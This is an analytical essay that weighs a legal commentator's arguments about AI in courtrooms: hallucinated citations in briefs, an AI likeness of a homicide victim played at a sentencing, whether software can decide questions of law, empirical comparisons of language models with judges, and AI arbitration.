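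How much research a lawyer has to repeat depends on the kind of error. An invented case takes only minutes to expose. To catch an invented quotation, someone has to open the decision and look for the passage, and to catch a misdescribed ruling, they have to read the decision carefully. Stevens is right that only fresh research will find the missing authorities that worried Sasso.

A search result alone is not enough to verify a case, even in a traditional database. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his sanctions ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with its citations linked, and took several days to fix the problem, according to UNC Law Library.

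### The Pelkey video

The courtroom use of AI that Stevens has condemned most strongly was disclosed from the outset. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a road rage incident in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. At the sentencing on 1 May 2025, after a retrial, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed the court. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, and her husband and a business partner made the video from a clip of about four and a half minutes and a funeral photograph.

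The likeness first said it was "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI," as Kim reported in *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). It then spoke of forgiveness and told Horcasitas that in another life he and Pelkey could have been friends. The defence did not object, and neither did Judge Todd Lang, who said he loved it and sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter.

In Mind Matters' *Dead Man "Returns" via Deepfake to Testify Against Killer*, Stevens called the video "a calculated emotional deception" and argued that courts should never allow such videos. He took the sentence, which was a year longer than the prosecutors had recommended, as proof that the tactic had worked. The longer sentence doesn't prove this, because nine other people had also spoken for Pelkey and the family had asked for the maximum. Stevens doesn't mention that the likeness forgave the killer. Lang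 mentioned the forgiveness and remarked that he hadn't heard the likeness ask for the maximum sentence.

Disclosure answers the charge of deception, at least about the technology, but not Stevens's main objection that the video put emotion above reason. A judge can know how someone made a video and still be moved by it. Lang plainly understood that the family was behind the words, yet told them that they had "allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it."

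Much of Stevens's case, though, is against victim impact statements in general, which the Supreme Court let states admit in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). He argues that they reward victims who have devoted families and do nothing for a murdered stranger with nobody to speak for them. The same objection would apply if Wales had read her script aloud. His objection to the AI itself is that a deepfake has no feelings to testify about and so can't be a competent witness. Grossman, whom Kim consulted, was less troubled, because the audience was a judge rather than a jury and the family hadn't offered the video as evidence.

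Horcasitas has appealed. The state and the family respond that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from others shown at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The appeal was still pending on 29 May 2026, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals' docket of that date in *State v. Horcasitas* (2026).

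### What disclosure, verification and sanctions can each do

Disclosure helps the judge and the other side see where to check more carefully. It could also show which tools cause trouble. Courts seldom learn this now: only 117 of the 587 American lawyer cases in Vaquill's count identify a tool, and between 30 and 40 of those identify a product sold to lawyers. But disclosure doesn't make a brief accurate, and because AI detectors are so unreliable, a lawyer who doesn't disclose may never be caught.

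Verification can keep a false citation out of court, but only if someone does it. A certificate that someone has checked the citations is weaker evidence than it looks. LoDuca swore to the *Mata* brief without reading the cases it cited.

Sanctions come afterwards, and most are modest. Vaquill puts the median payment in the American lawyer cases at $3,000, although one Oregon case cost more than $110,000 and the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers for six months. Sanctions may most clearly affect what lawyers do once someone has found the error. When the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it wrote that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

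Except for California's new law, these measures apply only when someone files a document in court, and an agency can rely on an AI-written report without filing anything. California's law also requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify the AI output they use outside court, which might cover a memo by an agency's lawyer. It would not cover a report on the economy or public health by the agency's other staff, which is the kind of document Stevens was worried about.

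## Why does Stevens think AI cannot judge cases, and is he right?

In April 2023, Stevens asked readers of Mind Matters to imagine designing "CourtGPT", a program that would take the facts of a dispute between two parties, apply the law and rule for one of them. CourtGPT would decide only questions of law, and a jury would decide questions of fact, such as which witness to believe. His argument therefore does not rely on the difficulty of establishing facts, which decided his own parking-ticket trial. He still concluded that nobody could write the program.

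### The CourtGPT argument

His reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can program a computer to do a task only if they can first describe, in ordinary language, how to do it.
2. Judges cannot describe how they reach their decisions.
3. Therefore nobody can program a computer to decide cases as judges do.

The first premise comes from conventional software design. Stevens divided CourtGPT into seven modules. The first would diagram the facts, and the next three would find the statutes, legal principles and precedents that might apply. The fifth would apply the law to the facts, the sixth would check how closely the precedents fitted, and the last would deliver a ruling in a reasonable time. Programmers would have to specify each module's input, operations and output. Stevens thought this would be a huge job even before they reached the part that decides the case,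 which he called the Judge Module.

Stevens based his second premise on a 1998 article by Dan Simon, a professor. *A Psychological Model of Judicial Decision Making* quotes eminent American judges on their own thinking. Benjamin Cardozo, a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a judge would find it far from easy to describe a process "he had followed a thousand times and more". Others compared judging to brewing, cooking or carpentry, or attributed it to a hunch. Stevens concluded that judging is "an intellectual hot mess", and that the idea of writing code to deliver a hunch belongs in satire.

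Simon's article is odd support for such a strong conclusion. By Stevens's own account, Simon was trying to describe how judges decide, and thought the idea of a hunch was too vague to explain much until someone explored it. Stevens quotes the judges' confessions at length but never says what model Simon proposed. The confessions show that judges can't describe their thinking by introspection, but there may be other ways to describe it.

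A bigger problem is that Stevens extended the first premise to "every decent chatbot". The premise holds for a tax program or a decision tree, but not for chatbots built on language models. Developers specify how a language model learns, but they do not, and could not, write out the steps by which it answers a question about trespass.

Three months earlier, in Mind Matters' *You've Got a Robot Lawyer in Your Pocket*, Stevens had described a system of this kind, a neural network that goes through tens of thousands of X-rays, along with people's interpretations of them, and finds patterns it can generalise. No radiologist has to put those patterns into words first. Stevens treated law differently because no two lawsuits are alike. He may be right about that, but it is a separate argument. It implies that law is hard to learn from examples, and to find out how hard, we have to test systems trained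 on them.

### Can software learn judging from published opinions?

Stevens anticipated this reply. A CourtGPT built like ChatGPT would presumably learn from millions of published decisions, and he argued that these are the wrong material. Judges write opinions to persuade, so they select the principles and facts that support the result and present it as nearly certain. They leave out the stage at which they tried out one side of the case and then the other, so software can't learn that process from their opinions. Jerome Frank, another judge whom Simon quotes, called the process "wordless knowledge".

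This is a much better argument than the first. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made nearly the same point in a lecture in April 2026. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, he described a "paradox of the official story", in which a system trained on formal legal texts may reproduce the rhetoric of judging without whatever really motivates judges.

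Besides opinions, however, a language model can learn from briefs, which argue each side's case, and from dissents, in which judges explain what is wrong with the majority's result. More importantly, the argument shows at most that a model won't learn to think as a judge does. To conclude that it can't do "competent judicial analysis", Stevens must also assume that only a judge's mental process can produce competent decisions. Courts don't assume this about each other. When an appeals court reviews a question of law afresh, it considers whether the ruling was right, regardless of what the trial judge was thinking.

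### The Hawaii emergency

Stevens's most detailed example is the dispute over Hawaii's COVID lockdown, which he wrote about in Mind Matters in October 2022. Governor David Ige declared an emergency on 4 March 2020 and kept issuing new proclamations into 2022. Under the state's emergency statute, a state of emergency "shall terminate automatically sixty days after" the governor proclaims it, or earlier if the governor ends it. Citizens who sued read this as a hard limit, after which the legislature had to take over. The state read it as ending an emergency only if the governor didn't renew it.

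Stevens argued that a programmer would have to choose between these readings in advance, for instance by writing a rule that time limits on power are always absolute. The software's answer would then be "whatever the programmers thought was the correct answer". He added a deeper objection from Robert J. Marks's *Non-Computable You*, that computers can run algorithms but can't gain understanding. In Stevens's view, a court has to understand the separation of powers and the harms of tyranny. The Hawaii courts sided with the governor, which Stevens attributed to "worldview, not computation".

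He didn't tell readers that he had worked on such a case. He later said he had written the briefs for a suit that went through Hawaii's trial, appellate and supreme courts. That history matches *For Our Rights v. Ige*, which a Hawaii corporation and a group of residents filed in September 2020. The trial court dismissed it that November, and the appeals court rejected the plaintiffs' main argument in February 2022. The last step was the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court's *Order Rejecting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2022), dated 20 June.

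It is almost certainly the same case, though the court papers don't prove it. The appeals court listed other lawyers as counsel, and Walden (2020) reported on a separate suit that had lost on the same 60-day argument. But Stevens has said that he writes briefs for other lawyers to present, which would explain why his name is missing. In his October article, he calls the dispute "a recent true case" and credits "a citizens group's lawyers" with exposing a flaw in the governor's position. Readers deserved to know that he had probably been on the losing side, especially since he blamed the loss on the judges' worldview.

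The judges gave more ordinary reasons. Writing for the appeals court in *For Our Rights v. Ige*, Leonard (2022) said that the 60-day clause doesn't forbid a second proclamation about the same emergency. Another clause makes the governor the "sole judge" of whether an emergency exists, and courts must construe the act liberally. The plaintiffs had cited rulings from Wisconsin and Michigan, but the statutes there, unlike Hawaii's, expressly require the legislature to approve a longer emergency. At oral argument, the plaintiffs conceded that nothing in the legislative history supported their reading.

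Leonard also treated the limit as more than a formality. In her reading, the governor may not "extend" an old emergency and must make a new finding each time that an emergency exists, although he needn't point to new circumstances. She didn't reach the constitutional questions, because the trial court hadn't decided them. The human judges settled the statute's meaning without ruling on the separation of powers, which Stevens spent much of his article saying a machine would have trouble with.

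One of the three judges agreed only with the result on this point, so the reasoning was open to dispute. But that reasoning consists of comparing clauses and statutes, which a language model can do without a programmer deciding beforehand what Hawaii's law means. A pocket calculator is deterministic, yet its designers don't know the answer to every sum, so Stevens was wrong to infer that software must rule as its programmers would because it is deterministic.

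Marks's claim is harder to test. Even if he is right that no machine understands anything, a machine could still reach the same rulings as a good judge, just as an X-ray system can find a tumour without knowing what illness is. The claim counts against AI judges only if a court owes people understanding as well as correct results.

### Bees and recantations

Stevens had also discussed a case in which he thought an AI court would do as well as a human one. In 2022 a California appeals court held that bumblebees could count as fish under the state's Endangered Species Act. The act protects fish but doesn't mention insects, and the Fish and Game Code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, as Stanford Law School's *California Ruling That Bees Are Fish Is Sea Change for Environmental Law* explains. Stevens argued in Mind Matters' *Did the Court Really Say Bees Are Fish* that an AI court would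 have ruled the same way, because California law allows the interpretation. He left only the question of whether such laws are good to people.

That concession is hard to reconcile with the Hawaii article. Both cases turned on the wording of a statute, and the main difference is that California's definition is more explicit. If software can handle the California case, its limit in the Hawaii case depends on how clear the text is rather than on an inability to understand.

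Stevens raises a different worry with the example of an Arizona witness who said that the police had misreported him. The courts called this a "recantation", but Stevens objected because the witness denied ever making the original statement. He told Marks on the Mind Matters podcast that an AI would do no better, because it would pick up the word "recanted" from the prosecution's papers and treat it as settled.

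A language model may well be prone to that error, but if Stevens is right, human judges made it in this case. It is also not unusual for a judge to adopt one side's account. The trial judge in *For Our Rights* wrote that the court agreed with the state's arguments and incorporated them. The plaintiffs complained that she had given no further reasoning, but the appeals court found nothing wrong with her approach.

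### How language models compare with judges

Stevens wrote this before researchers had compared language models with judges in any detail. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, who were less bound by precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic, as law students had done in the same experiment.

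Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had the chatbot Claude draft and then lightly edited, they describe asking GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This result fits poorly with the claim that software returns the answer its makers have in mind. Posner and Saran didn't build GPT-4o, but they couldn't get the behaviour they wanted from it.

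A later paper by the same pair, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger hurt in a friend's car. It varied the sympathy of the parties, the place of the accident, and whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 was correct every time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry*. Posner said in his lecture that human judges were inconsistent when deciding which jurisdiction's law applied, and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong in doing so.

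Posner doesn't think these results favour the machines. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. In his view, experienced judges depart from a rule because they know when it would produce an injustice. But they may instead be letting irrelevant facts sway them. The war crimes experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because it measured whether sympathy influenced the judges, not whether it should have. Stevens can't easily side with Posner, because he told Marks that he wants judges simply to apply the law, and his main complaint about the Pelkey video was that it put emotion above reason.

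*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases involving rape and violence with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. But consistent sentences are fair only if they are about right, and the best benchmark the researchers had for that was the judges' own average.

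These experiments used facts written out in advance. The results therefore count against Stevens's prediction that a system like CourtGPT, which was to decide only questions of law, could not work. They offer no evidence about trials with live witnesses.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest non-profit arbitrator in the United States, already offers an AI Arbitrator similar to CourtGPT. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let a neutral outsider decide. The AI Arbitrator takes only construction disputes that can be decided from written documents alone.

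Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president and a former chief justice of Michigan, described the process in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. A series of AI agents breaks each side's claims into their legal elements and matches the evidence to the elements it supports. The system then shows the parties its summary for them to confirm or correct. A human arbitrator reviews the draft decision before it becomes final.

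Those steps closely resemble Stevens's first five modules. He was right that designers would have to divide up the work, but they did not need a complete description of how a judge thinks. The restriction to documents also fits his views, because no one has to decide whether a witness is credible. But few construction disputes would pass his box-check test, since nobody can list all the possible answers in advance. The AI Arbitrator had only one case when McCormack gave the interview, so there was no track record to assess. A human also reviews the result, so it isn't an example of AI making the final decision.

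Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) make bolder claims for Arbitrus, a rival product they built, in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*. They ran it on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. Two of the three run the company that sells it. Their headline figures count defects in the written opinions, and an opinion with perfect citations can still reach the wrong result.

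### For and against AI judges

Jack Kieffaber, the third author, argues in a Harvard law journal for replacing human judges with AI (Kieffaber, 2026). He compares the present moment in law to Deep Blue's arrival in chess, citing a 2024 insurance case in which a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked why judges can't use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. Kieffaber imagines a system, "Judge.ai", in which all law is statute and anyone can query the statute to learn whether a planned act is legal. The answer would bind the system in any later dispute. People would know for certain whether an act was legal before they did it, which no human court can offer them. He accepts that this system would end humanity's role in justice, and thinks textualists, who want judges to stick to the words of the law, should welcome it.

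The Hawaii statute, for example, left unclear whether a governor could proclaim the same emergency twice, so someone had to choose a reading. Judge.ai would settle on one reading early and apply it to everybody, which is predictable but doesn't help if the reading is bad. McCormack, who thinks the law should be more predictable in most cases, would still leave new statutes and open constitutional questions to human judges.

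The argument against AI judges that bears most directly on Marks's claim is in Afrouzi's 2024 paper *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, and it would hold even if an AI judge never made a mistake. Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns in existing texts and predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true explanation is that certain words tend to follow certain others, which gives him no reason to pay. Afrouzi argues that a legal decision needs the right rationale as well as the right outcome, and that no AI that works by correlation can supply that rationale.

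One could reply that the monster's opinion would contain all the judge's reasons, and Tom could check them against the statute. Afrouzi would answer that the monster didn't decide on the basis of those reasons. But according to Stevens, human judges often don't decide on the basis of their published reasons either, so anyone who accepts his account of opinions will struggle to use this objection against machines alone. Afrouzi also notes a smaller difference that may still hold, which is that a judge's reasons are at least an attempt to justify the result.

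### What is left for human judges?

Whether AI can judge a witness's credibility remains an open question, because neither the experiments nor the AAA's service has tested it on live testimony. Human skill at this shouldn't be assumed, since Marks's own example was of judges who were bad at reading people face to face.

The right to be heard can also be an argument for AI judging. McCormack cites research showing that people accept a loss more readily if they feel that the decision-maker listened and explained the result. She regards patient listening as an advantage of AI, and points out that 92 percent of Americans can't afford help with their legal problems. A system that checks its summary with both sides might be an improvement for someone whose alternative is a rushed hearing without a lawyer. But one case can't show whether people feel heard once they know that no person has listened.

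Legitimacy depends partly on what the public will accept. A Texas trial judge told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in his work on an election case. In February 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel warned in response that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource their judgment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). But opinion is less uniform than that warning implies. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) cites a study in which Black participants rated courts that used AI as more legitimate than white and Hispanic participants did. It also describes Chinese courts that use software to draft judgments and Brazilian courts that are building their own generative AI for core judicial work.

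Accountability is the strongest argument for Stevens's conclusion, though he hardly uses it. Posner said that when a case is so close that it could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Hawaii's emergency statute later led to such a case. A new governor declared an emergency over affordable housing in 2023 and renewed it every 60 days, and the state supreme court upheld the declaration and its renewals in September 2025. Eddins (2025) wrote the unanimous opinion, which created a test for governors' emergency powers, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Puts Guardrails on Governors Executive Powers* (2025). A language model could have drafted a test, perhaps a better one, but only the justices had the authority to make it law, and they had to put their names to it.
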